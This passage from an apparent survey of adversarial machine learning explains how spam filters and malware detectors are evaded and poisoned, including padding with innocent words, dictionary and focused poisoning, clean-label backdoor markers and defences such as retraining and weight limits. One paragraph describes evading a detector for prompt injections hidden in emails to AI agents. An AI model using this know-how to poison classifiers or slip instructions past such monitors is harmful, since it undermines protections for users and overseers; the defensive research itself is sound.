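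Meyer (2004), a SpamBayes developer, repeated the Wittel/Wu test within months, though with the same advertisement. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, he objected to the original test partly because the advertisement had almost no headers, which SpamBayes normally relies on. The legitimate mail and the spam also came from different collections, so the filter may learn how the collections differ rather than how spam differs from legitimate mail. When Meyer used similar public collections, the attack worked, and SpamBayes labelled 781 of 1,000 versions legitimate when 100 common words were added. He then trained SpamBayes on his own mail, using three training methods, and it labelled none of 21,000 padded versions legitimate. Many did become "unsure", including 903 of 1,000 in the worst case.

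These results conflict less than they seem to. Padding did badly against filters trained on one person's mail because a stranger can't easily guess which words such a filter treats as legitimate. An early mailing list message, *spam classification breaker*, gives the example of a user whose filter trusts "Berkshire" and "Marriott", perhaps because he once stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire. It also describes a way around this, which its author had seen only rarely. The spammer finds something the victim posted to a public mailing list and sends the spam as a reply that quotes the whole post. This gives him the victim's vocabulary, but he has to prepare a separate message for every victim. A filter shared by many users, like Lowd and Meek's, is an easier target because the same list of words works for every user.

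Deployed filters also used evidence that adding words could not remove. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues replaced suspicious words with harmless synonyms in 100 spam messages from May 2007, partly because blocks of added words had themselves become a sign of spam. In their most aggressive setting, DSPAM, a mainly Bayesian filter, missed 56 messages, up from 25, while SpamAssassin, which adds up points from many different tests, missed 32, also up from 25. The share of messages that received the highest spam score from SpamAssassin's Bayesian component fell from 30% to 2%. But a single link to a blacklisted site could add more than 10 points, and SpamAssassin flagged any message that reached 5.

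### Retraining on padded spam

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. They rejected detecting lists of unrelated words, because a spammer can search the web for ordinary paragraphs rich in good words and paste those in instead.

To test retraining, they split their 10,000 test messages into halves. In the first half, they padded each spam message with random picks from a list of 1,000 good words, one at a time, until it passed the filter. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the message as it was. They then added several copies of this half to the original training data, to give it more influence, and tested the retrained filters on the other half. The table shows how padding changed the amount of spam each filter blocked, compared with the original filter on unpadded spam.

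| Spam padded with | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| First words found, before retraining | 62.5% less | 99.8% less |
| First words found, after retraining | 0.02% more | 0.3% more |
| Best words found, before retraining | 87.2% less | 99.9% less |
| Best words found, after retraining | 1.4% more | 0.15% less |

Before retraining, logistic regression blocked almost no padded spam. Afterwards, both filters did about as well against padded spam as they had against ordinary spam, and they got no worse at catching unpadded spam. This is a striking recovery for such a simple measure, but the experiment favored the defender. Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies by looking at performance on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new mail. They also don't report searching for good words again against the retrained filters. A spammer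 with an account could repeat the same procedures, and each side would then have to keep responding to the other. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that the filter can be retrained before spammers find new words.

The table also doesn't show the effect on legitimate mail. Retraining works by making the filter treat the spammer's chosen words as weaker evidence that a message is legitimate, but people use those words in ordinary messages too. Wittel and Wu had already asked for research on whether retraining on messages padded with common words would raise the false positive rate. If it does, retraining also gives a spammer a way to poison the filter, as it did with POPFile.

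### A filter that expects padding

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to adjust the filter before the padded spam arrived. They treat filtering as a game in which each player has gains and losses. In their simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses 1 point for each word he adds. He pads a message with the fewest words that will get it past naive Bayes, and leaves it unpadded if this would take more than 20.

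If the filter's designer knows these costs, he can work out what the spammer will do to any given message. Let *x* be the spam message as first written and *A*(*x*) the version the spammer sends. The probability that spam arrives in the form *x*′ is then

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

The sum covers every original message that the spammer would turn into *x*′. A message may barely pass a plain filter and contain several of the words that naive Bayes scores as most innocent. The adjusted filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer could have disguised as this one, and flags it if the total is high enough.

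They tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. When they treated a false positive as ten times as bad as a missed spam message, naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages without an attack and all 481 when the spammer added words. The adjusted filter missed 93 of the padded messages and had no false positives, while naive Bayes had two. In another version of the game, where the spammer swaps words for synonyms, the adjustment reduced missed spam from 408 messages to 164.

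Lowd and Meek objected that the method unrealistically assumes that the attacker knows everything about the original filter, pads every message optimally, and doesn't know the filter has been adjusted. Dalvi and colleagues themselves thought each side was unlikely to know the other's costs exactly, though they expected rough guesses to be possible.

The adjustment's most important assumption is that the spammer doesn't know about it. Consider a message that naive Bayes would flag but that a few added words would disguise. Under the formula, a spammer would always pad this message, so the unpadded version has zero probability under spam and the adjusted filter passes it. This helps to explain why the false positives disappeared, but it also lets a spammer who knows about the adjustment evade the filter by not padding. In the Ling-Spam test, padding could disguise all 387 messages that naive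 Bayes had caught, so by the same formula all of them would get through unpadded. The single-round experiments could not reveal this because they used only spam that the attacker had altered in the way the formula assumes.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns, with the spammer choosing new words and the filter relearning its weights in each round. The two sides never reached a stable state. The filter learned to associate the spammer's good words with spam, so the spammer switched to others. The old words then lost their association with spam, and the spammer could use them again. A retrained filter that forgets old spam too quickly has the same problem. Lowd and Meek's filters kept all 500,000 original examples, but went through only one round.

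### Tests on neural filters since 2025

These experiments are about twenty years old, and the filters in them are simple by today's standards. In a neural filter, the effect of a word depends on the text around it rather than on a fixed weight. This could make padding less effective, but the recent public tests discussed here don't reliably measure how much.

Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained spam filters based on BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. To choose words to add to the spam, they used an older type of classifier, a support vector machine trained on word counts. They took the words that most affected its classifications and kept those that occurred only in legitimate mail. They inserted these words at different places in the spam, either as a list or within sentences, and concluded that the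 language models were vulnerable.

Their filters, however, read at most the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each message. Padding at the start of an email can therefore push the advertisement out of the part the filter reads, so a success with this method doesn't show that the filter weighed the added words against the advertisement. Padding at the end of a longer email may never reach the filter. The models are also far smaller and older than the language models available in 2026.

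In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) built six neural filters and attacked them by changing characters, words and sentences, and by using whole paragraphs written by AI. They also chose words to attack using a neural network's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each word. But their mail came from three public collections, the newest from 2007. Neither this study nor Tang and Li's tests a filter that a large mail provider uses.

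*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (September 2026) reports a test closer to Lowd and Meek's experiment, although its detector is linear rather than neural. The detector looks for emails in which attackers hide instructions to an AI agent that reads the user's email. Padding these messages with random harmless emails did not reduce the share of attacks it caught, and padding them with the harmless emails it scored as least risky had only a modest effect. Repeating the words with the most negative weights, which included "please", "design" and "minutes", did cause it to miss attacks, but the attacker had to know the model to choose those words.

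## Poisoning the training data so that features change their meaning

An attacker who can place messages in a spam filter's training data can change how the filter scores words, so he doesn't have to find words that it already treats as innocent to pad his spam. He can make ordinary words count as signs of spam, so that the filter blocks legitimate mail, or make a word of his choice count as innocent, so that the filter lets his own messages through.

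### How far 101 messages can move a word's score

SpamBayes calculates a word's score from four counts. *N<sub>S</sub>* and *N<sub>H</sub>* are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data (the H stands for "ham", the filter builders' name for legitimate mail). *N<sub>S</sub>*(*w*) and *N<sub>H</sub>*(*w*) are the numbers of those messages that contain the word *w*. The raw score that Nelson and colleagues describe compares the share of spam messages containing the word with the same share for legitimate mail:

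$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

A word that is equally common in both classes scores 0.5, and a word that occurs only in spam scores 1.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 5/(5 + 50), or 0.09, which is fairly strong evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the filter's owner trains on them as spam. These messages make up 1% of the enlarged training set. The word now occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score is

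$$\frac{106/5101}{106/5101+50/5000}=0.68$$

The word has become mild evidence of spam. The formula treats the two classes alike, so poisoning can also make a word associated with spam look legitimate. A word that occurs in 50 spam messages and 5 legitimate ones starts with a score of 0.91. If 101 messages containing it enter the training data labeled as legitimate, its score falls to 0.32.

Common words move much less. A word in 500 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages goes from 0.20 to only 0.23 after 101 spam messages, because the attacker's messages are few compared with those that already contain it. Words that the filter has never seen move the most. SpamBayes pulls each raw score towards a starting value *x*, and pulls harder when the word is rare:

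$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *s* sets how strongly the score is pulled toward *x*. If *x* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, a new word scores 0.5 and has no influence on the verdict. After the filter trains on 101 spam messages containing the word, the word scores 0.995.

This matters because legitimate mail contains many rare and new words, such as the names of people, places and projects. If a legitimate message has ten words like the first example, each scoring 0.09, SpamBayes combines these scores into a total below 0.001, which is clearly legitimate. When the attack raises all ten scores to 0.68, the total rises to 0.84 and the filter labels the message "unsure". If the message also has three words that were new to the filter before the attack, the total exceeds 0.99 and the filter labels it spam.

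### Spam that contains a whole dictionary

The dictionary attack applies this shift to as many words as possible. The attacker hopes that users will lose so much legitimate mail that they switch the filter off.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack in 2008 on a collection from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). It has 39,399 legitimate messages, based on the internal email of the energy company Enron, and 52,790 spam messages. Its compilers tried to avoid obvious signs that the spam had been added, which had weakened earlier tests of SpamBayes. The main experiment trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and measured how it classified legitimate mail it had not seen.

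One version of the attack used the 98,568 words in a spell-checker's dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet messages. The two lists shared about 61,000 words. The Usenet list, which also had slang and common misspellings that people use in real email, did more damage. When attack emails containing the Usenet words made up 1% of the training data, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could include every possible word, and the filter soon labelled all legitimate mail as spam. The attacks had little effect on how the filter classified spam.

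An earlier experiment had a similar result. Graham-Cumming reports that in 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam and used it to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In the first test, the share that were legitimate therefore roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%.

The attacker includes so many words because each extra word can only help him. Nelson and colleagues derive this from two properties of SpamBayes. It scores every word separately, so adding one word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other, and a message's total score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best to include every word he can. If he knows exactly which message he wants to block, he needs only the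 words of that message.

This reasoning assumes that the filter scores each word separately. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so it could fit the attack messages by changing each weight only slightly. Raising 90,000 weights by 0.001 each would add 90 to the score of a message containing all those words, but only 0.1 to an ordinary message containing 100 of them. This form of the dictionary attack should therefore do much less harm to a logistic regression filter. Nelson and colleagues did not test such a filter, and an attacker could design different messages to poison it.

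The 1% figure also understates how much text the attacker supplies. When the attack messages were 2% of the training set, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many tokens (words and similar units) as all the original mail, and the spell-checker version contained 7 times as many. Each Usenet attack message was about as long as 300 ordinary messages.

The attack is hard to carry out without such long messages. Suppose the owner rejects any message of more than 900 words. The attacker then needs 100 messages to send each of the 90,000 words once, and 10,100 messages to send each word 101 times. By then the number of spam messages in the training data has tripled, and the word that started at 0.09 reaches only 0.41. SpamBayes ignores scores in that range, so the word stops counting as evidence of legitimate mail but doesn't become evidence of spam.

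### Blocking one particular message

An attacker who wants to block a specific message can send much shorter spam. In what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, he fills the spam with words he expects that message to contain, such as the names in a rival's bid.

For this test, they chose 20 legitimate messages at random as targets. Each time, they trained SpamBayes on 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 300 attack messages. (The paper gives this as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) The simulated attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. When he guessed 30% of the words, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With half the words guessed but only 100 attack messages, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

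With only 20 targets these percentages are rough, but the formula explains why partial knowledge is so effective. Guessing a word correctly raises its score far more than missing it lowers the score. For example, a word in this smaller training set might occur in 5 spam and 50 legitimate messages. If the attacker guesses it, 300 attack messages raise its score from 0.09 to 0.84. If he misses it, the score falls only to 0.08, because the attack adds spam that doesn't contain the word.

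A focused attack is also harder to notice than a dictionary attack, which damages the filter's performance on mail the owner already has. A focused attack may affect only a message that hasn't arrived yet. This is why Reject On Negative Impact, a screening test discussed later, caught dictionary attack messages but not focused ones.

### Legitimate traffic that scores worse than a worm

SpamBayes can learn that a word indicates legitimate email, and the dictionary attack undoes that learning. A filter that uses only evidence of harm doesn't learn such associations, but an attacker can still poison it. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, describe how to do this to Polygraph, their earlier system for detecting worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer.

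Polygraph can use naive Bayes to recognise a worm's network traffic, but it counts only features that are more common in worm traffic than in innocuous traffic. Adding benign-looking features to a worm therefore cannot lower its score. The correlated outlier attack raises the score of legitimate traffic instead.

The attacker looks for a type of legitimate request that makes up a small share of legitimate traffic, say 5%, and has several features, say ten, that rarely occur elsewhere. For each copy of the worm, he picks three of these features at random and includes them. Each feature then occurs in 30% of worm traffic and 5% of legitimate traffic, a ratio of 6, so Polygraph counts it as evidence of a worm.

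Suppose also that the features the worm can't do without occur in 0.01% of innocuous traffic, which gives them a ratio of 10,000. Polygraph multiplies the ratios, as its independence assumption allows:

| | Ratio in favour of "worm" |
|---|---|
| Worm with three of the added features | 10,000 × 6³ ≈ 2.2 million |
| Legitimate request with all ten | 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million |

The legitimate request looks about 28 times more like a worm than the worm does. Yet no copy of the worm has all ten features, so their presence together should show that the request is legitimate. Polygraph instead classifies the request as a worm because it counts ten features that occur together as ten separate pieces of evidence.

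More generally, suppose the worm carries a fraction β of α added features, and each of them occurs in a share *p* of innocuous traffic, with *p* less than β. If *P*(*W* | −) is the share of innocuous traffic that has the worm's essential features, the attack succeeds when

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{p}\right)^{\beta\alpha-\alpha}\le P(W\mid -)$$

In the example, the left side is 6<sup>−7</sup>, or about 0.0000036, well below the right side of 0.0001. The attacker can thus misjudge the frequency of his chosen features considerably and still succeed. More training data doesn't help, because every new copy of the worm follows the same pattern.

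Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks this type of legitimate request, and raising it enough to spare the requests lets every copy of the worm through. Polygraph limits its false positives in advance, so if these requests are more common than that limit allows, it will miss the worm.

All the attacker's examples have correct labels, since they really are worms. He can also get around a defense proposed by Polygraph's designers, which was to take innocuous traffic from old recordings, made before an attacker could know which features his worm would need. He can plant the added features in ordinary traffic long before he has a worm, then use them once he has one. Newsome and colleagues work out the conditions for this attack mathematically but, as Nelson and colleagues point out, did not evaluate it against a real system.

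### Making spam words less suspicious

Correctly labelled spam can also help other spam get through. In SpamBayes's formula, a spam word's score falls if the total number of spam messages grows while the number containing the word stays the same. A word that appears in 50 of 5,000 spam messages and 5 of 5,000 legitimate ones scores 0.91. If the filter then learns from 50,000 more spam messages without the word, the score falls to 0.48.

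Graham-Cumming tested this idea in 2006 on an ordinary naive Bayes filter that retrained itself on its own classifications. He sent it messages that had the header of a real spam message and a single made-up word, such as "HLAHEJGE", as the body. The filter classified these messages as spam because of their headers, then trained on them as spam. Without the attack, it caught 99.8% of the 3,417 real spam messages in his test. After 341,700 attack messages, it caught about 97%, missing 101, but classified legitimate mail slightly more accurately.

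Graham-Cumming's attack required more than 3,000 extra messages for each advertisement delivered. Deleting rarely seen words from the filter's records, or not retraining on automatic verdicts, would stop it. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", which seems right for his own attack. But two years later, Nelson and colleagues needed only 101 messages, though very long ones, to make SpamBayes nearly useless.

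An attacker needs training examples labelled legitimate to directly make a chosen word look innocent, as in the shift from 0.91 to 0.32. Nelson and colleagues did not use such examples but expected them to allow stronger attacks. Their follow-up, *Misleading Learners* (2009), added an attack that gets spam into the victim's inbox.

### Teaching a malware detector to trust a marker

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) distinguishes between poisoning a malware detector by adding new files and by changing the labels of existing ones. Unlike changing labels, adding files doesn't require access to the labels, because antivirus engines will correctly label a harmless program with a marker as harmless. Researchers call adding such correctly labeled files a clean-label attack.

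Severi and colleagues first had to decide what to put in the marker. Many malware detectors have no fixed weight for each feature, so the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a detector's score for a file among the file's features. A positive SHAP value means the feature moved the score towards "malware", and a negative one means it moved the score towards "harmless". Many features are numbers, such as file size, so a marker is a set of features with particular values.

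They tried two strategies. The first picks the features that matter most to the detector and gives them values that are rare or only weakly associated with either class. Other training files then provide little evidence against the link between these values and harmlessness, so the detector learns it readily, but the poisoned files are unusual and easier to find. The second strategy starts with the feature and value that count most strongly as evidence of harmlessness, picks the next feature using only files with that value, and repeats. Every combination it produces already occurs in real harmless files, so the poisoned files are harder to distinguish from them.

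The main test used EMBER, a public collection of data on Windows programs, with 2,351 features per file and 600,000 labelled training files. Severi and colleagues attacked a detector built from decision trees and one from a neural network. They also attacked PDF and Android detectors. The table shows how much malware carrying the marker each detector still caught, as a share of what it had caught before the attack.

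| Detector | Features the attacker could change | Poisoned share of training files | Marked malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, decision trees | Any (marker of 8) | 1% | Under 3% |
| Windows, neural network | Any (marker of 32) | 1% | 5% |
| Windows, decision trees | 17 that a tool can edit | 1% | 56% |
| Windows, neural network | 17 that a tool can edit | 1% | 41% |
| PDF, decision trees | 30 that a tool can edit | 1.5% | 21% |
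| Android, linear | Permissions and hardware requests (marker of 30) | 2% | 43% |

The first two rows are for an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in harmless files, which isn't possible with real programs. Most EMBER features come from hashing, a calculation that condenses many properties of a file into a few numbers and is very hard to reverse. Others can't be changed without changing another feature. Excluding these left Severi and colleagues with 17 features that their editing tool could set. With those, the attack still got roughly half of the marked malware through. The figures in the first two rows come from the more conspicuous strategy. With the strategy that blends in, the detectors caught 83% and 85% of the marked malware.

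The Android detector is the most similar to a spam filter, because it adds up a weight for each feature present. The attacker only added features, by requesting permissions or hardware access in an app's manifest (the file that lists what the app needs), and did not have to remove anything suspicious from the malware.

Severi and colleagues also checked whether the edited Windows programs still behaved as before. They took 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and tried to add the markers for each of the two detectors. Some files could not be marked, mostly because they were already larger than the marker allowed. An automated analysis still labeled all the marked harmless programs as harmless, and neither of two commercial antivirus engines changed its verdict on any of them. Between 61% and 66% of the marked malware still worked.

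The attacker needs to know which features the detector uses, but he doesn't need a copy of the detector. When he could only submit files and see the output, again changing just the 17 features, the decision trees caught about 45% of the marked malware. The attack is much weaker when the attacker faces several limits at once. When he could change only 17 features, practised on a different model, had only a fifth of the training data and used a marker that blends in, 1% poisoning lowered detection by only about 11 percentage points, and lowering it by 40 points took 4% poisoning.

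Poisoning 1% of EMBER takes 6,000 files, but a company may train on far more data. With a set of 10 million files, the attacker would have to get 100,000 files to the company, all of which pass as harmless. The owner is unlikely to notice the attack through ordinary testing, though. In the tests with freely chosen features, the decision trees' accuracy on normal files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Users soon notice a dictionary attack because they lose mail, but a marker has no visible effect until malware contains it.

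### Markers that are harder to find

Checking the trained detector itself can reveal that it was poisoned. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, tested this with MNTD, which trains a second classifier on examples of clean and poisoned models. Against the stealthiest version of Severi and colleagues' attack, MNTD had an AUC of 0.919, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 92% of the time.

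Yang and colleagues thought the attack was easy to detect because its marker protects any malware that carries it. A malware author has little reason to protect competitors' programs, so Yang and colleagues designed a marker that works only for the author's own. Programs by the same author usually share some characteristics. Their attack searches for a marker that makes the detector classify a program as harmless only if the program also has those characteristics. The detector should still classify other malware with the marker as malicious.

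The search alternates between improving the marker and retraining an imitation of the poisoned detector. It penalises large markers and rewards three results: the author's malware with the marker gets past the detector, other malware with the marker is still caught, and harmless apps with the marker are still classified as harmless. To put the marker into real apps, Yang and colleagues assembled it from pieces of code taken from harmless apps. This code can bring in extra features, which made the attack slightly easier to detect.

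The attack was tested on 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. It protected the chosen malware, greatly reduced the effect on other malware, and evaded MNTD and three other detection methods. A detector that only adds up weights couldn't learn this association properly, because the marker would subtract the same amount from every file's score and so help any malware with a small enough margin, whoever wrote it. Learning how features interact lets a detector avoid double counting, but here it also lets the attacker protect malware more selectively.

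*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) studies one step of the attack, choosing the marker's values, separately from choosing its features. It compares strategies by how well the attack works, how accurate the detector remains on clean files and how easily a screening method finds the poisoned ones. Severi and colleagues had already found a conflict between effectiveness and stealth, since unusual markers work better but common ones are harder to spot.

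*RAMP* (2026) extends the attack to detectors that read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of features chosen by engineers, so the marker can be a change to the bytes themselves. The attacker uses the detector's outputs to develop this change, then submits a small number of changed files to a crowdsourced collection. The owner later continues training the existing detector on new files, including the attacker's.

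### Attempts against deployed systems

In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe how Google used clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" to rate senders and learn new rules. They warn that labels can be wrong even if nobody votes dishonestly. Users report only mistakes, and many never report anything, so the company has to choose other messages as examples of correct classification. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the training data as legitimate. Google used several rules of thumb to reduce this risk.

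*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) reported that spammers were using bots to control large collections of hijacked webmail accounts. In this "vote gaming attack", the accounts receive spam and mark it "not spam", so the filter treats it as legitimate and the sending addresses stay in use for longer.

Bursztein, writing from inside Google, describes attackers who used the same kind of false report to try to skew Gmail's filter. He also warns that attackers can do the opposite and report legitimate content as abusive. His examples are a campaign of one-star reviews against CNN's app and a black-market discussion of how to use Google against a competitor, but neither shows a poisoned spam filter.

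In the antivirus industry, the false alarms that followed the disputed VirusTotal uploads of 2012 resembled the result of a dictionary attack.

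## Limiting how much any one feature can count

Nine added words were enough to defeat Lowd and Meek's logistic regression filter because a few words had very large negative weights. A designer can forbid such weights, or penalise them during training, so that the filter relies on more features. The attacker then has to add more benign-looking features to get the same message through.

### The fewest words that can work

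Suppose a spam message has a margin of *m*, and no weight in the filter is below −*B*. Each added word lowers the score by at most *B*, so *k* words lower it by at most *kB*. The message can only get through if *kB* is at least *m*, which means that

$$k\ge\frac{m}{B}$$

If the margin is 3, three words can be enough when the most negative weight is −1.0, but the spammer needs at least fifteen when it is −0.2. These minimums hold however much the spammer knows about the filter, but only if each word counts once. Pasting in the same word 1,000 times, as in the POPFile attack, otherwise amounts to adding 1,000 features. If the spammer can also remove suspicious features, *B* must also be at least as large as the largest positive weight.

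The guarantee depends on the ratio of the margin to the largest negative weight. Dividing every weight and the threshold by five reduces a weight of −1.0 to −0.2, but it also reduces the margin from 3 to 0.6, so three innocent words are still enough to get the message through. Capping the weights also changes the margin. If every weight must lie between −0.2 and 0.2 and the threshold is zero, a message needs at least fifteen spam words to reach a margin of 3 (leaving aside the constant that the filter adds to every score). A short advertisement with four spam words has a margin of at most 0.8, so four innocent words weighted −0.2 will get it through. With equal limits on positive and negative weights, the spammer never needs more than one innocent word at the limit per spam word. A designer can increase the number needed by limiting negative weights more tightly than positive ones.

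In Lowd and Meek's two filters, an attacker needed several times the guaranteed minimum number of words. For the median caught spam message, which had a margin of 1, the formula gives at least two words for logistic regression (1/0.63) and at least eight for naive Bayes (1/0.13), but the best word lists needed 9 and 29 words, respectively. Few words had weights near the extreme, so the attacker soon had to use weaker ones. If a filter has many weights exactly at the limit, the attacker can come much closer to the minimum.

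### Penalising large weights during training

The oldest way to keep weights small is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises. For logistic regression, Lowd and Meek's version amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_{j}\log P(y_j\mid X_j)+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\lambda_i^2$$

The first sum is small when the filter assigns a high probability to the correct label *y<sub>j</sub>* of each training message *X<sub>j</sub>*. The second sum is the penalty on the weights λ<sub>i</sub>, and a smaller σ² makes it stronger.

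A penalty on the squared weights favours spreading weight across many words. If ten words always occur together, giving each a weight of 0.1 has the same effect on the score as giving one of them a weight of 1, but the squares add up to only 0.1 instead of 1. Training may still give one word a large weight if it predicts the label much better than any other.

Lowd and Meek reduced σ² from 0.1 to 0.01, which makes the penalty ten times as strong. Each good word attack then needed 60% to 100% more words. The shortest list would grow from 9 words to between 14 and 18, still well below the 29 needed against naive Bayes. The spammer also needed more test messages to find the words, but at most three times as many. Lowd and Meek expected that reducing σ² further would make the filter harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary mail. They had chosen 0.1 because it gave the best results on mail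 held back for tuning.

Globerson and Roweis (2006) thought regularisation was too generic, because it spreads the weights without taking into account what an opponent would do. They instead trained classifiers to withstand the worst possible deletion of features, and applied the method to spam and handwritten digits. The method is meant for spammers who disguise suspicious words, for example by misspelling them, rather than those who add innocent words.

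### Averaging models that see different words

Kolcz and Teo's *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (2009) proposed several ways to make weights more even. One method trains many linear filters on the same messages, gives each a different random selection of the words, and averages their weights. This produces a single list of weights, so classifying a message takes no longer than with one ordinary filter.

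Leaving words out at random helps because models trained without a strong word put more weight on weaker words that occur in the same messages. Those weaker words then have a larger share of the total weight when the models are averaged. Without this shift, the omissions would only reduce the average weight of strong and weak words alike.

In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested this method on a public collection of 75,419 emails from 2007. They also tested bagging, which gives each model a random sample of the messages instead of the words. They trained the filters on 20,000 emails, tested them on the next 20,000, and used 20,000 words as features. Without an attack, a single logistic regression filter caught 99.4% of spam, averaged over false positive rates from 0% to 10%, and the versions that combined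 multiple models caught 99.6% or 99.7%.

The gain in security was also small. Against an attacker who knew all the weights, bagging always helped, but averaging over different selections of words helped logistic regression only slightly. It didn't help a support vector machine, another method for learning a weight for each feature, except against an attacker who chose words at random. The attacker's knowledge mattered much more. An attacker who knew the weights could reduce the share of spam that logistic regression caught to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words per message, with or without averaging. An attacker with a partly scrambled ranking of the words had to change more than 60, and one with a random ranking had to change more than 400. Every filter missed all spam once the attacker changed enough words.

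The same study examined SpamAssassin, whose developers adjust the learned weights by hand because they consider the originals too unreliable against attackers. Biggio and colleagues measured how even the weights were on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means all weights are the same size. The hand-tuned weights scored 0.60, compared with 0.20 for logistic regression and 0.15 for a support vector machine trained on the same tests. The hand-tuned weights were also much more robust against an attacker who knew the weights.

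The hand-tuned weights caught 97.4% of ordinary spam, compared with 98.4% for logistic regression, which means they missed about 60% more spam. They also had no advantage against an attacker with only a rough idea of which tests mattered, and did worse than the learned weights against random changes. When weights are even, almost any change helps the attacker a little, whereas a filter that relies on a few strong features is safe as long as the attacker doesn't find them.

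### Hard limits in an Android malware detector

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, set explicit limits on feature weights. They began with Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones. It records which permissions an app requests, system functions it calls, and network addresses it contains, along with similar properties. A support vector machine then gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present in the app.

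Their argument for limits starts from the average drop in score per changed feature. If *f*(*x*) is the score of a malicious app and *f*(*x*′) its score after *K* changes, then

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{K}\le\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}|\le\max_j|w_j|$$

Here *w*<sub>(1)</sub> is the weight with the largest absolute value, *w*<sub>(2)</sub> the next largest, and so on. The attacker's best strategy is to change the features with the largest weights, but changing any one feature lowers the score by at most |*w*<sub>(1)</sub>|. The margin guarantee follows from the first and last parts of the inequality.

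The modified detector, which they call Sec-SVM, solves this problem:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{d}w_k^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w_k^{\text{lb}}\le w_k\le w_k^{\text{ub}},\qquad k=1,\dots,d$$

The score *f*(*x*) is the sum of the weights of the features present plus a constant *b*. The label *y<sub>i</sub>* is +1 for malware and −1 for a harmless app. The first term penalises large weights. The second penalises every training app that is on the wrong side of the threshold, or on the right side by less than 1, and *C* sets how much this second penalty counts. An ordinary support vector machine minimises the same expression but lacks the last line, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit.

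Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on a small batch of apps, then moves any weight that has crossed a limit back to it. Further training adjusts other weights to reduce the remaining errors, so the detector relies more on features that an ordinary detector hardly uses. Training an ordinary detector and trimming its weights afterwards lacks this advantage because it leaves the other weights unchanged.

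Demontis and colleagues used data from 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. They labelled an app malicious if at least five antivirus scanners on VirusTotal flagged it and harmless if none did. They kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features, trained each detector on 30,000 apps, and repeated the experiment ten times. The simulated attacker could add any feature and remove features found in the app's code, but could not remove those in its manifest, because the app needs its permissions to work.

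When the attacker knew all the weights, two changes per app reduced the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Sec-SVM's rate fell that far after fifteen changes, which is 7.5 times as many, though the paper describes the improvement as about ten times. The largest weight was 2.5 in the ordinary detector, about 1 in an averaged one and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary detector, and the averaged detector detected the most, over 96%. A version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which the attacker can't remove, detected significantly less. Restricting a detector to features that are hard to remove therefore reduced accuracy much more than limiting the weights did.

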